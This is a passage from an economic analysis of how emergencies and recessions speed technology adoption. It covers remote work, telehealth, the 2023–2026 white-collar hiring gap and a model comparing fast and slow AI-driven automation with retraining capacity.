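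Telehealth, or medical care by video or telephone, rose even faster. The best figures come from Medicare, the public health insurance for Americans over 65 and some younger disabled people. *Medicare Beneficiary Use of Telehealth Visits* (2020), from ASPE, the US Health Department's research office, counted about 2,000 primary care visits a week by telehealth in February 2020 and 1.28 million a week in April. By May the number had fallen to about 700,000. According to CMS's *Medicare Telehealth Trends Report* (2026), 48 percent of Medicare patients who received a service available by telehealth used telehealth at least once in 2020, compared with 25 percent in 2023 and 23 percent in 2025.

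Online shopping changed least. Its share of US retail sales grew from 0.6 percent in late 1999 to about 11 percent in late 2019, jumped to about 16 percent in the second quarter of 2020, and fell by roughly two percentage points as shops reopened. It has since climbed to 17.1 percent, according to Census Bureau figures in FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026).

| What people did | Before | Peak | Latest |
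|---|---|---|---|
| Full paid workdays at home | 7% (2019) | 62% (May 2020) | About 26% (July 2026) |
| Medicare primary care visits by telehealth | 0.1% (February 2020) | 43.5% (April 2020) | No comparable figure |
| Medicare patients using telehealth in the quarter | 6.9% (early 2020, including March) | 46.7% (spring 2020) | 12.5% (spring 2025) |
| Retail sales online | About 11% (late 2019) | About 16% (spring 2020) | 17.1% (spring 2026) |

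The quarterly telehealth figures come from *What to Know About Medicare Coverage of Telehealth* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. KFF describes current use as nearly twice the pre-pandemic level. The true increase must be larger, because its baseline quarter includes the last weeks of March 2020, when the surge had begun.

### Rules that kept patients in the waiting room

Before March 2020, Medicare generally paid for telehealth only in rural areas, and patients there usually had to travel to a clinic for the call. The call had to include video, and the doctor had to have treated the patient within the previous three years.

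The Health Department waived many of these restrictions in March. Patients in both urban and rural areas could now attend appointments from home, many of them by ordinary telephone. The department also relaxed its enforcement of privacy rules for video calls. The waiver was a trigger because it removed the same obstacle for millions of patients at once, just as fear of infection gave them a strong reason to avoid clinics.

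Telehealth faced obstacles besides payment rules. In April 2020, San Francisco and Phoenix had similarly few Medicare patients in hospital with COVID-19, but telehealth provided 60 percent of primary care visits in San Francisco and 38 percent in Phoenix. ASPE concluded that use depended partly on how ready doctors and patients were. Telehealth also rose less among rural doctors than urban ones, and broadband was scarcer in rural areas.

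Licensing rules held back care across state lines. KFF notes that a doctor still generally needs a licence in the state where the patient is, although some states have agreements that make it easier to practise in several states. The rule makes little difference to people who see a doctor near home.

Online shops needed no such permission. Many people who bought their groceries in person in 2019 had probably never tried ordering them online, or preferred to choose their own produce. When going to the shop became dangerous, they had a reason to learn to order online.

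### Why offices had to switch together

Remote work had a different problem, because working from home is much less useful when everyone else is in the office. For example, a worker with ten colleagues might value skipping her commute at $20 a day, but lose the equivalent of $5 for each colleague who is in the office, because she misses what they say before and after meetings.

If all ten colleagues are in the office, she would lose $50 to save $20, so she goes in. If all ten are at home, she can meet them by video and lose nothing, so going in would waste $20. Both outcomes are stable, since nobody gains by being the only one to change. In general, staying at home is worthwhile when

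cN(1 − x) < s

where s is the saving from not commuting, c the loss for each colleague in the office, N the number of colleagues, and x the share of them at home. With these numbers, x has to exceed 0.6. If an emergency sends nine of her ten colleagues home, she will want to stay at home after it ends, and so will they. If it sends only five home, they will drift back.

The example also shows how technology can improve for years with little effect. Suppose better video software cuts the loss from $5 to $3 per colleague. The tipping point falls from 60 percent of colleagues at home to 33 percent, but if everyone is still in the office, nobody switches to working from home. The loss would have to fall below $2 before anyone would stay home while the others went in. Until then, there is a deployment overhang in which everyone misses out on $20 a day, but nobody would gain by switching alone.

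Monte and colleagues built a similar model of whole cities, in which working downtown is more productive and more pleasant when many others do too. They estimate that most of the largest US cities had two stable outcomes before the pandemic, and that lockdowns pushed many of them from one to the other. Phone location data fit this account. Trips to city centres fell by about three quarters in April 2020 in both large and small cities. By July 2022 they had returned to normal in cities with fewer than 150,000 jobs, but had settled at about 60 percent of their old level in cities with more than 1.5 million jobs. A sudden improvement in remote work is a less likely explanation, because remote workers' pay relative to that of similar office workers hardly changed between 2018 and 2022.

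But Barrero, Bloom and Davis found that people in the most sparsely populated fifth of the country were still working a quarter of their days at home in 2023, so coordination probably explains only part of the change. Companies also made different choices about the same work. In 2022, 45 percent of Honda's US advertisements for engineers allowed some remote work, compared with 8 percent of Ford's and none of Tesla's. All three shares had been near zero in 2019.

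A shock can also move people to a worse outcome. In the example, everyone is better off at home, but Monte and colleagues estimate that residents of cities stuck with low commuting are 2.3 percent worse off on average, because the contact they lose is worth more to them than avoiding the commute.

### Why some of the change lasted

In *Why Working From Home Will Stick*, Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) attribute much of the persistence of remote work to what people learned by trying it. Most American workers found that they got more done at home than they had expected, and employers planned more home days for workers whose productivity had exceeded expectations by more. A single firm could not easily have learned this from its own trial, because its customers and suppliers would still have expected to meet in person. Working from home also lost much of its stigma, and people had spent money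 on equipment for it. In January 2021, Barrero and colleagues used their surveys to forecast that about 22 percent of workdays would continue to be worked from home, which was slightly too low.

Remote work also persisted more where lockdowns had lasted longer. Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025), in *A new equilibrium*, compared office workers in Australian states that had long lockdowns after the first national one with similar workers in states that had hardly any. In 2020 and 2021, the long lockdowns raised the share of hours worked at home by 28 percentage points. In the next two years, 10 of those points remained. The rise that remained was 12 points in Victoria, which had 206 extra days of lockdown, 9 points in New South Wales, which had 90, and zero in the Australian Capital Territory, which had 46.

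Where lockdowns lasted longer, people had time to make changes that were hard to reverse. In the states with long lockdowns, employers gave up office space in city centres and mentioned home working more often in job advertisements. Workers moved house more often, and those who moved went further from the centre. Very little of the increase in full-time remote work lasted, but about half of the increase in people doing at least some work at home did. In the US, 26 percent of full-time employees now split their week between home and workplace, and 12 percent are fully remote.

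Telehealth lasted best where patients mainly need to talk. Between 2021 and 2023, it provided more than 45 percent of visits for mental health conditions, but only 3.3 percent of other visits (HealthDay, *Use of Telehealth Much Greater for Mental Health Versus Non-Mental Health Conditions*, 2026). A doctor who needs to feel a lump or take blood still has to see the patient in person.

A lapse in the Medicare waiver in October 2025 showed how much the remaining telehealth use depends on it. Congress had extended the relaxed rules several times but made only a few permanent, and the rest expired during that month's government shutdown. In the first 17 days, telehealth visits in traditional Medicare fell by 24 percent from their level of the previous three months, according to Brown University research reported by PYMNTS, a business news site. They fell by 13 percent in Medicare Advantage, the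 privately run version, whose plans could keep paying for telehealth. The American Telemedicine Association, a trade group, estimated that about 30 percent of hospitals and health systems had stopped offering telehealth to Medicare patients (Becker's Hospital Review, *Health systems pause Medicare telehealth visits during government shutdown*). Most visits continued, but many of those were for mental health, which Medicare still covered at home. Congress restored the rules in November and has since extended them to the end of 2027.

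The adoption that lasted after the emergency is a rough measure of how much overhang there had been. By this measure, remote work had a large overhang, equal to almost a fifth of all paid workdays, though some of that became worthwhile only after people had bought equipment and moved house. Online shopping had very little. Its share of sales had been rising by about 0.9 percentage points a year before the pandemic, and at that pace it would have reached roughly 17 percent by mid-2026 anyway. The pandemic brought forward several years of growth, but the share later returned to its earlier trend.

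### Could AI agents spread within weeks?

Millions of people could start working from home in March 2020 because they already owned most of what they needed. By 2018, more than 70 percent of American adults had broadband at home, and firms could sign up for video calls and file sharing within a day. AI agents only partly meet this condition, because an office worker can open one on her existing computer but connecting it to her firm's records takes longer.

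Networks also had room for the extra traffic. Many households had bought their connections to stream films in the evening, so the same lines could carry meetings during the day. AI agents, by contrast, depend on chips that are already busy, which would slow any rush to adopt agents.

Remote work could spread without firms first redesigning the work, and hardly anyone needed much retraining. A claims clerk at home read the same files, followed the same rules and asked the same manager for approval. A clerk who starts using an AI agent, however, has to learn which claims to give it and how to spot its mistakes.

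Suspending rules could trigger AI adoption too, but it would often be a bigger step than it was for telehealth. Medicare's restrictions were mostly about where patients were and how they reached the doctor, and after the waiver patients still saw a qualified doctor, often one they knew. A rule requiring a doctor to sign every drug refill is meant to prevent dangerous prescriptions, so a government would need more confidence in the AI before suspending that rule. A large insurer's decision to pay for AI services would be closer to what happened in 2020, if clinics were ready to offer them and payment was the last obstacle.

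Most uses of AI don't require other firms to switch at the same time, so AI has less of the kind of overhang that the pandemic released in offices by hitting all firms at once. Exceptions are likely where both sides of a transaction have to change. For example, hospitals and insurers could let their AI agents settle bills with each other, but neither side would gain much by going first.

The pandemic also closed offices, so managers who distrusted remote work had to try it, and many changed their minds. Nothing comparable forces firms to try AI agents, although a recession might push some to.

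The biggest difference from AI adoption is that remote work changed where people did their jobs without replacing them. Workers had strong reasons to make it succeed, and on average they would still like about half a day more at home each week than they get. A clerk who expects an AI agent to take her job has much less reason to explain to it how she handles difficult claims.

Remote work was also easy to undo, since an employer that disliked the results could call people back to the office. An insurer that dismisses thirty experienced clerks may not be able to rehire them if its AI agents make costly mistakes. That risk should make firms more cautious about replacing staff, but it also means that a rush into AI agents would be harder to reverse than the rush into remote work.

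## Recessions, routine jobs and the white-collar hiring gap of 2023 to 2026

A recession might push firms into using AI agents, much as the pandemic pushed them into remote work. Some economists think that firms put off automating while business is good and do so in the next downturn, when they have to cut costs anyway. If so, a recession could make AI use catch up suddenly, because many firms would face that pressure in the same months.

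### Routine jobs and jobless recoveries

The main evidence comes from routine jobs in the United States. Economists call a task routine if it follows rules that someone could write down in advance, which makes it easier to automate. Routine jobs include clerical and sales work in offices and machine operation in factories. Most require middling skill, and their share of US employment has been shrinking for decades.

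Jaimovich and Siu (2020), in *Job Polarization and Jobless Recoveries*, found that essentially all the losses of routine jobs occurred in downturns, so routine employment fell in steps. For example, an insurer with ten more clerks than it needed might keep them through the good years, dismiss them in a slump and not replace them when business picked up.

This could explain why recent US recoveries have brought so few jobs. In the two years after a recession's low point, employment used to grow by a little over 5 percent, but since 1990 it has grown by just under 1 percent, according to figures in Graetz and Michaels (2017), *Is Modern Technology Responsible for Jobless Recoveries?* Jaimovich and Siu found that routine occupations account for the difference.

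Factories can be expected to shed workers in a recession, but these jobs didn't come back afterwards. Machines are only one possible explanation, since firms also moved routine work to cheaper workers abroad. The evidence for this pattern comes from only three recessions, which began in 1990, 2001 and 2007.

### Job advertisements after 2008

Hershbein and Kahn (2016), in *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, looked for signs of reorganisation inside firms. They used nearly 100 million online job advertisements from 2007 and 2010–2015 to compare US metropolitan areas that the 2007–09 recession hit hard with areas it hit lightly.

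An area's own job losses would have been a poor measure of the recession's severity, because they also reflect local events such as people moving in or out. Hershbein and Kahn instead predicted each area's job growth from its mix of industries:

predicted growth = sum over all industries of (industry's share of local jobs × industry's national job growth)

Suppose construction employs 20 percent of workers in one city and 5 percent in another, and construction employment falls by a fifth nationally. The formula predicts that construction losses will eliminate 4 percent of all jobs in the first city and 1 percent in the second.

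Job advertisements in hard-hit areas became about 5 percentage points more likely to ask for education or experience than those in lightly hit areas, and 2 to 3 points more likely to ask for computer or analytical skills. Unemployment in the two kinds of area converged within a few years of the recession, but most of the gap in requirements remained at the end of 2015.

Employers kept their higher requirements as unemployment fell, which suggests they hadn't simply become choosier because so many graduates were looking for work. Hard-hit areas also adopted more personal computers, and the firms that invested most were more likely to raise their requirements. Hershbein and Kahn conclude that the recession sped up a shift towards new technology and the more skilled workers who use it. The evidence is indirect, because employers may not hire the people they advertise for, and a count of computers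 doesn't show what they replaced.

The study's results for office jobs are a reason not to expect mass layoffs from AI. In hard-hit areas, routine factory workers lost their jobs more often, and factory employment stayed lower. Routine office workers were laid off only slightly more often, and their employment did not fall relative to other areas. Their jobs came to require more skill, and their wages rose modestly. After 2008, the downturn seems to have changed office work more than it eliminated it, although people without the newly required experience would have found it harder to get an office job.

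### Why firms might wait for a slump

Reorganising an office disrupts its work, and the disruption costs less when there is less work to do. A firm gains from reorganising if

B > K + πd

where B is the total value of the later savings, K the direct cost, π the normal monthly profit and d the number of months' work lost. Suppose the savings are worth $1.2 million, the direct cost is $500,000 and the firm loses two months' work. If it normally makes $500,000 a month, reorganising costs $1.5 million in all, so it should wait. If a recession cuts profits to $200,000 a month, the cost falls to $900,000 and the firm should go ahead.

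Layoffs are also easier in a recession. A manager who dismisses clerks in a record year has to explain why, and the remaining staff may start looking for other jobs. In a slump everyone expects cuts, and a firm that cuts too deeply can easily rehire. Managers also pay more attention to costs when sales stop growing, especially if a bank refuses to extend the firm's credit. Some inefficient firms close, and more automated competitors take their customers.

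The firm in the example had no overhang during the boom, but a firm whose managers were too busy with growth to notice a worthwhile saving would have had one. A recession could make both firms automate at once, and an outside observer would have trouble telling them apart.

However, a firm that can't borrow may be unable to pay for new technology. Graetz and Michaels found that the use of information technology, like the use of other capital, grows more slowly in recessions. This doesn't necessarily contradict Hershbein and Kahn, who found that the gap in computers between hard-hit and lightly hit areas appeared only after the recession. Credit should matter less for AI because firms can rent it, though they would still have to pay upfront to integrate it.

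### Other rich countries

If recessions generally trigger automation, the pattern should show up outside the United States. Graetz and Michaels looked for it in 71 recessions in 17 rich countries between 1970 and 2011. They scored 28 industries by how routine their work was:

routine intensity = ln [R / (A × M)]

R measures finger dexterity and working to precise limits, A measures mathematics and planning, and M measures eye-hand-foot coordination. Finance and retail scored high, while agriculture and education scored low.

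After 1985, recoveries in the more routine industries produced fewer jobs in the United States, as expected from the spread of computers, but across all 17 countries they did not. There was also no such change in industries more exposed to robots or among workers with a middle level of education. The one partial exception was industries with a lot of computer equipment, which added jobs more slowly in the first year of a recovery but not in the second.

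Other rich countries had also been losing middle-skill jobs to technology, so this is strong evidence against a general rule that firms wait for recessions to automate. But it is less decisive than it looks, because after 1985 employment in routine industries grew more slowly over the long run in the United States but not elsewhere. Other countries may therefore have had fewer job losses to concentrate in recessions.

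Graetz and Michaels suggest that the US may differ because its firms adopted technology differently, because unemployment benefits lasted longer during downturns, or because weaker unions made workers easier to replace, according to a summary by IZA, a German labour research institute. If unions are the reason, a recession would lead firms to start using unused AI capability faster in the US than in countries where workers can resist dismissal.

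All of this evidence is about routine work, but language models can also do tasks that economists class as non-routine, such as drafting a legal argument or analysing a budget. The history therefore applies more directly to claims clerks than to lawyers.

### The missing white-collar jobs

White-collar employment in the US has been falling without a recession. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a November estimate by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo. By that estimate, the US has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million (4.5 percent) fewer than the 33.4 million or so it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019.

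White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the gap to slow hiring rather than layoffs.

The size of the gap depends on the trend line. Growth from 2005 to 2019 is a reasonable guide to what would have happened next, but it doesn't account for the effect of higher interest rates on how many people firms wanted to employ.

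Firms also appear to have had too many office workers in April 2023. If white-collar employment is 31.9 million after a fall of 700,000, it was 32.6 million then. That was above the trend line if the trend rises by more than about 0.7 percent a year, in which case some of the lost jobs were a correction of earlier over-hiring. But a correction alone would have brought employment back to the trend, and it is now 1.5 million below.

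### Young workers in exposed occupations

If AI is reducing hiring, the effect should be strongest among people looking for their first jobs in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen tested this in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), using monthly records from ADP, the largest US payroll software provider. In the November 2025 version, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations was stable.

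The 16 percent figure adjusts for changes that affect a whole firm, so if a bank hires fewer people of every kind because interest rates have risen, that doesn't count towards the decline. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them, and it remained when the researchers left out technology firms.

Recent graduates show a similar pattern. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among graduates of the college majors most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13 percent, partly because more of them went into lower-paying industries. Hill (2026), in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market*, considers this stronger evidence that AI is involved, but notes that a correction in technology hiring could still explain part of it.

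In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Ahn and Carollo of the Federal Reserve Board looked at workers of all ages. Since language models appeared, the chance of finding work has fallen more for unemployed people from AI-intensive jobs than for other groups. The risk of losing a job has hardly changed by comparison for people in AI-intensive work. Ahn and Carollo estimate that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment (the rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump) by about 0.2 percentage points. The estimate is very uncertain, and job-finding among workers from AI-intensive jobs has recently shown signs of recovery.

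Other researchers find little or no effect on employment. Ahn and Carollo cite 2025 studies by the Budget Lab at Yale and the Economic Innovation Group that found no relationship between AI exposure and recent changes in employment or unemployment. *AI and jobs*, a 2025 review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, reports effects smaller than 1 percent in Denmark.

*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, measured exposure to AI by what people used Claude for. It found no detectable effect on employment but a 6.7 percent decline in real wage growth in the most exposed occupations. The decline was largest among service workers and absent among top earners. This pattern is odd if AI is the cause, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues find that better-paid occupations are generally more exposed. The result also conflicts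 with that of Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that firms adjusted mainly through employment, not pay.

The studies may disagree partly because they count different workers. Suppose 22- to 25-year-olds make up a tenth of an occupation's workforce. If their employment falls by 16 percent and everyone else's stays the same, total employment falls by 1.6 percent. A study of all workers could easily miss that, even though the 16 percent fall would matter a great deal to someone graduating that year.

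### Interest rates and over-hiring

Firms began cutting white-collar jobs too early for AI to have started the decline. Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), a February summary, dates the start of the losses in finance, information and professional services to late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out.

Higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring fit the timing better. The Federal Reserve raised rates steeply in 2022 and 2023, which made expansion more expensive. *Low hiring has Gen-Z White Collar Jobs in Neutral*, an analysis by the payroll company Gusto, reports that many professional services firms had hired aggressively in 2021 and 2022. An overstaffed firm can stop hiring until enough employees leave, and most of the people it would have hired are young.

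Both causes do less to explain why young people in exposed occupations did worse than their colleagues in the same firms. Interest rates could still be part of the reason, if they led firms to cancel new projects that would have needed junior analysts. But AI is the simpler explanation for a decline concentrated in the work it automates.

Most likely, interest rates and over-hiring started the slowdown, and AI has since made it worse for young people in exposed occupations. How much of the 1.5 million is due to AI is unknown. Ahn and Carollo's 0.2 points would be about 340,000 people in a labour force of roughly 170 million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because someone who can't get an office job and works in a restaurant instead is missing from white-collar employment but isn't unemployed.

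### Displacement without layoffs

A firm can shrink quickly without dismissing anyone, as AT&T did before its cutovers to dial. Suppose a share q of the staff leaves each year, and the firm used to replace them all. If it now hires a share f fewer people than before, the proportion of the staff it has lost after t years is

f × [1 − (1 − q)^t]

With a fifth of the staff leaving each year, the losses are:

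| Cut in hiring | Staff lost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 7% |
| 25% | 5% | 12% | 17% |
| 50% | 10% | 24% | 34% |
| 100% | 20% | 49% | 67% |

A firm that stops hiring loses about half its staff in three years. Cutting hiring by 10 percent shrinks the staff by 5 percent over the same period, which is about the size of the white-collar gap. Few people would notice if an employer went from hiring 20 people a year to hiring 18.

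Layoff figures would not show any of this, and unemployment figures might show little of it. A graduate who never gets an office job is not counted as laid off, and she may not be counted as unemployed if she takes a worse-paid job, goes back to university or stops looking. Gusto reports that the share of 20- to 28-year-olds who are working or looking for work has fallen since April 2025. Firms may be using AI in place of people they would otherwise have hired, without official statistics recording any jobs lost to it.

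But slow hiring can hide displacement only if it is gradual. When many firms cut hiring at once, their employees have fewer places to go, so fewer of them quit. Ahn and Carollo found that workers in AI-intensive jobs have become less likely to switch employers, and that this decline, too, has been larger than for other workers. If the share of staff leaving each year falls from a fifth to a tenth, a complete hiring freeze shrinks the staff by only 27 percent in three years, and a firm that wants to shrink faster has to dismiss people.

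### What a recession would test

If a recession began now, researchers could test whether firms cut more jobs in occupations exposed to AI than in similar but less exposed ones, and whether they left those jobs unfilled once sales recovered. They could repeat Hershbein and Kahn's comparison of hard-hit and lightly hit cities, using spending on AI agents instead of spending on personal computers. This would take years, because researchers would have to wait for the recovery to see which jobs were permanently lost.

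The first wave of layoffs would be weak evidence that AI was replacing office workers. Firms cut office staff in recessions with or without AI, and a chief executive may attribute the cuts to a new AI strategy rather than admit that customers are leaving. Even a lasting fall in jobs wouldn't prove that the agents worked well, since a firm could be accepting worse service to save money.

A mild effect would be just as hard to interpret. Recessions might not trigger automation, or agents might not yet have been reliable enough to replace the workers firms wanted to cut. Firms might also have already made the easiest savings by hiring fewer young people since 2023, which would leave less delayed adoption to release in the recession.

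However, a recession would make displacement easier to see. Fewer workers quit when vacancies are scarce, so firms couldn't rely on departures to reduce staff. An insurer that planned to let its claims department shrink over five years might instead dismiss half of the clerks within a few months.

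## A model of the same automation arriving in 4 years or in 15

Suppose firms will eventually automate about a third of the work that people do today. In November 2026, the Argentine economist Eduardo Levy Yeyati published a model of how much it matters whether they take four years or fifteen (*Too fast to adjust*, Levy Yeyati, 2026). Firms in the model end up automating the same amount of work on every path, and only the speed differs.

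### From adoption to displacement

Adoption follows the logistic curve. Firms eventually automate 35 percent of all labour, and they have done a tenth of this when the model starts. Each worker's worth of automated labour displaces one worker, so the flow of newly displaced people, as a share of the workforce per year, is

Φ = ī × κ × a(1 − a)

where ī is the 35 percent, κ is the speed of adoption, and a is the share of the eventual automation that firms have already carried out. Since a(1 − a) is never more than a quarter, the flow peaks at īκ/4, which is proportional to speed.

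Both paths displace 31.5 percent of the workforce in total. On the slow path, κ is 0.30, the 10–90 time is 14.6 years, and displacement peaks at 0.35 × 0.30 / 4, or about 2.6 percent of the workforce a year. On the fast path, κ is 1, the 10–90 time is 4.4 years, and the peak is 0.35 × 1 / 4, or 8.75 percent a year. In a labour force of 170 million, roughly that of the United States, those peaks are about 4.5 million and 15 million people a year.

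The slow path takes about as long as the 21 innovations mentioned earlier took on average. The fast path is about as steep as the adoption of hybrid corn in Iowa, but across a whole economy.

### The retraining queue

Displaced workers then retrain and look for new jobs. The number who succeed each year is

M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

where U is the number of people in the queue, Z is the most that the system can handle in a year, and ρ is the rate at which people would finish if there were no crowding. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year, based on US training records, which means an average of nine and a half months. His main scenario sets Z at 2.625 percent of the workforce a year, exactly the slow path's peak.

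When the queue is short, nearly everyone moves through at their own pace. When it is long, completions get close to the limit, and each extra person mostly makes the others wait longer. Putting different queues into the formula gives:

| People in the queue | People finishing each year | Average time to finish if the queue stays this long |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | Almost none | 9.5 months |
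| 1% of the workforce | 1.0% | 1 year |
| 5% | 2.4% | 2.1 years |
| 10% | 2.6% | 3.8 years |
| 20% | 2.6% | 7.6 years |

In the model, firms displace 28 percent of the workforce while adoption rises from 10 to 90 percent. On the fast path this takes 4.4 years, and the retraining system can retrain at most 11.5 percent of the workforce in that time. At least a sixth of the workforce would still be waiting for retraining at the end or would have given up. On the slow path it takes 14.6 years, long enough to retrain 38 percent if the system ran at full capacity throughout.

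### Giving up

From time to time, a displaced worker gets a chance to leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring early. She takes it if

d ≥ V

where d is what leaving is worth to her, including benefits and free time, and V is what staying is worth, which depends on her future pay and how long she expects to wait for it. Fast adoption lowers V by lengthening the wait. It also sends retrained workers into the remaining occupations in a rush, which pushes down wages there for a time. A 58-year-old claims clerk who would spend nine months training as a dental assistant might not spend four years on it, especially if the job at the end pays less than it used to.

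In the model, 8 percent of displaced workers permanently leave the labour force if the automation arrives over 15 years, compared with 26 percent if it arrives over 4. In a labour force of 170 million, that is about 4 million people on the slower timeline and 14 million on the faster one.

The 8 percent is an input, because Levy Yeyati chose the model's settings to match a January 2024 survey of displaced US workers. In that survey, the share who had left the labour force ranged from 4 percent of those under 35 to 18 percent of those aged 55 and over. The survey covers a single point in time, so it can't show whether those people came back later. He based the strength of workers' response on studies of unemployment benefits. In one, ten extra weeks of benefits cut a long-term unemployed person's monthly chance of leaving the labour force by half a percentage point, from about 9 percent.

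### Does the faster path pay?

Faster adoption brings the productivity gain forward, which is worth about 4.5 years of the full gain at the model's 4 percent discount rate. If automation eventually raises productivity by 10 percent, that is about 45 percent of one year's output. This benefit has to be set against the lost output of people who leave and the time others spend in the queue.

For the fast path to break even in market output, automation has to raise productivity by 12.0 percent in total. Extra departures from the labour force account for 8.1 points of this and extra time out of work for 3.8. Breaking even in welfare requires a smaller productivity gain, 7.2 percent, because people who leave the labour force get free time. Levy Yeyati values that time at 58 percent of the lost earnings, a figure from an experiment that offered job applicants different combinations of pay and hours.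 He gives displaced workers no extra weight, so a dollar gained by a shareholder cancels out a dollar lost by a clerk. Giving displaced workers more weight would raise the productivity gain needed to break even in welfare.

He compares these thresholds with three outside estimates of AI's effect on productivity: 1.4, 4.1 and 9.4 percent. Only the highest meets the welfare threshold in his main scenario, and none meets the output threshold.

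This comparison is probably too strict a test of the fast path, because the outside estimates don't assume that firms automate 35 percent of all labour. In the model, labour receives 60 percent of output, so the work still to be automated costs about 19 percent of output. If AI did that work at half the cost, the gain would be roughly 9.5 percent. At a tenth of the cost, it would be about 17 percent, enough to pass both tests. The case for speed depends heavily on how much AI costs, including integration and supervision.

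Retraining capacity also changes the thresholds, though not in a straight line:

| Capacity, share of workforce a year | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
| 2.63% | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.66% | 8.1% | 14.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

With plenty of retraining capacity, the system handles either speed fairly well. As capacity shrinks, outcomes worsen first on the fast path, so choosing it adds more harm. When capacity is very scarce, the slow path overwhelms the system too. At a capacity of 1.31 percent, 24 percent of displaced workers leave on the slow path and 45 percent on the fast one. Below that, so many leave even on the slow path that speeding up adds less harm. A country with almost no retraining would therefore have a lower break-even gain than one with a little more, but only because its slow transition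 would also go badly.

### Why a firm would go early anyway

A firm that displaces a worker at the peak also makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. Levy Yeyati estimates that, even on the slow path, one more displacement at the peak costs other workers the equivalent of 1.29 years of average earnings, or $95,000 at the average pay in his data of about $74,000 a year. One more displacement five years later costs them 0.46 years, or $34,000. Both figures are discounted to the start of the transition, but discounting explains only about $17,000 of the difference. Most of the rest comes from less crowding.

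The displaced worker's own loss is also larger at the peak, about $90,000 compared with $56,000. Waiting five years would therefore save workers about $95,000 in total, $61,000 of it for other people in the queue.

Suppose an insurer would gain $60,000 by replacing a clerk now instead of in five years. It goes ahead, and society is $35,000 worse off. If the insurer had to compensate the clerk for the extra harm to her, it would still replace her now, because it would owe her only $34,000 and wouldn't have to pay for the harm to other people. The example assumes that the insurer's gain is also society's gain, which would be wrong if, say, customers got worse service.

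In an earlier version of the model, published in February 2026, Levy Yeyati concluded that markets always adopt automation faster than the single best speed. The November version only compares particular speeds and dates, which is easier to defend.

### Four assumptions

The model takes the speed of automation as an input, so its results are not evidence that a four-year transition is likely. Some economists take that possibility seriously, including Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. In a July 2026 statement released by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, he said that AI may give societies "only a few years" to adapt, where steam, electricity and computers gave them decades. The model also assumes that adoption displaces workers at once, but firms can instead stop replacing people who leave, as AT&T did before its cutovers. If careers last 45 years, about a third of a workforce retires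 in 14.6 years and only a tenth in 4.4, so leaving out retirement probably makes the slow path look worse than it would be.

Retraining capacity is fixed in the model's main scenario, and nobody has measured it. In the US, the model's capacity would be about 4.5 million workers a year. The main federal programme for displaced workers trained about 37,000 in its 2024 programme year, so nearly all of the capacity would have to come from employers, colleges and people finding new jobs without formal training. If capacity grows by 5 percent a year, the welfare threshold falls only from 7.2 to 6.5 percent. In a companion paper, *Too Old to Adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026), older workers are less likely to complete retraining and more likely to give up, so an ageing workforce copes worse with automation at the same speed.

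The model assumes that AI does not raise productivity in the occupations that take in displaced workers. Its wage formula therefore implies that pay there ends up about 22 percent lower on the slow path and 18 percent lower on the fast one, where fewer people finish retraining and compete for jobs. A fall that large is hard to believe if AI also makes dental assistants more productive or creates new kinds of work. In the February version, Levy Yeyati acknowledged that leaving out such gains exaggerates how many people give up. He also found that an economy that creates new tasks quickly can safely adopt AI faster.

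Finally, in the model, the amount of labour that firms eventually automate doesn't depend on how fast they do it. In practice, a fast wave of layoffs could lead voters to demand permanent limits on AI, or it could make labour so cheap that firms automate less. Either could change the welfare threshold, which is 3.8 percent if firms eventually automate 25 percent of labour and 9.9 percent if they automate 45 percent.

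Competition could also push firms to automate too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, point out that displaced workers are also customers. Suppose that replacing a worker saves a firm $10,000 but costs its industry $15,000 in lost sales, spread evenly over ten firms. The firm loses only $1,500 in sales, so it gains by replacing the worker. But if all ten firms do the same, each saves $10,000 and loses $15,000 in sales. In this account, firms automate too much even if the transition is slow. The result depends on business owners spending a smaller share of their income in the industry than its workers do.

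### When workers can't borrow

Even if displaced workers never had to wait for retraining, firms might still automate too fast. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2024) reaches this conclusion in a model where displaced workers can't borrow. A clerk who loses her job may expect to earn a decent wage again in two years, but she has to pay rent now, and no bank will lend to her against her future wages. To have a dollar today, she would give up much more next year than a dollar plus interest at the market rate, which is the rate firms use to weigh future costs and benefits. Because automation lowers her income when she needs it most, slowing automation can be worthwhile even for a government that doesn't care about inequality.

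Beraja and Zorzi fitted their model to the automation of routine jobs in the United States since 1980. The best policy was a tax on automation investment that started at about 5 percent, rose to 6.5 or 7 percent over a decade, and had almost disappeared by year 25. With the tax, automation took 22 years to get halfway instead of 16. Workers in automated occupations gained the equivalent of 0.80 percent more consumption, while other workers lost 0.19 percent and later generations lost 0.08 percent. The overall gain was 0.20 percent.

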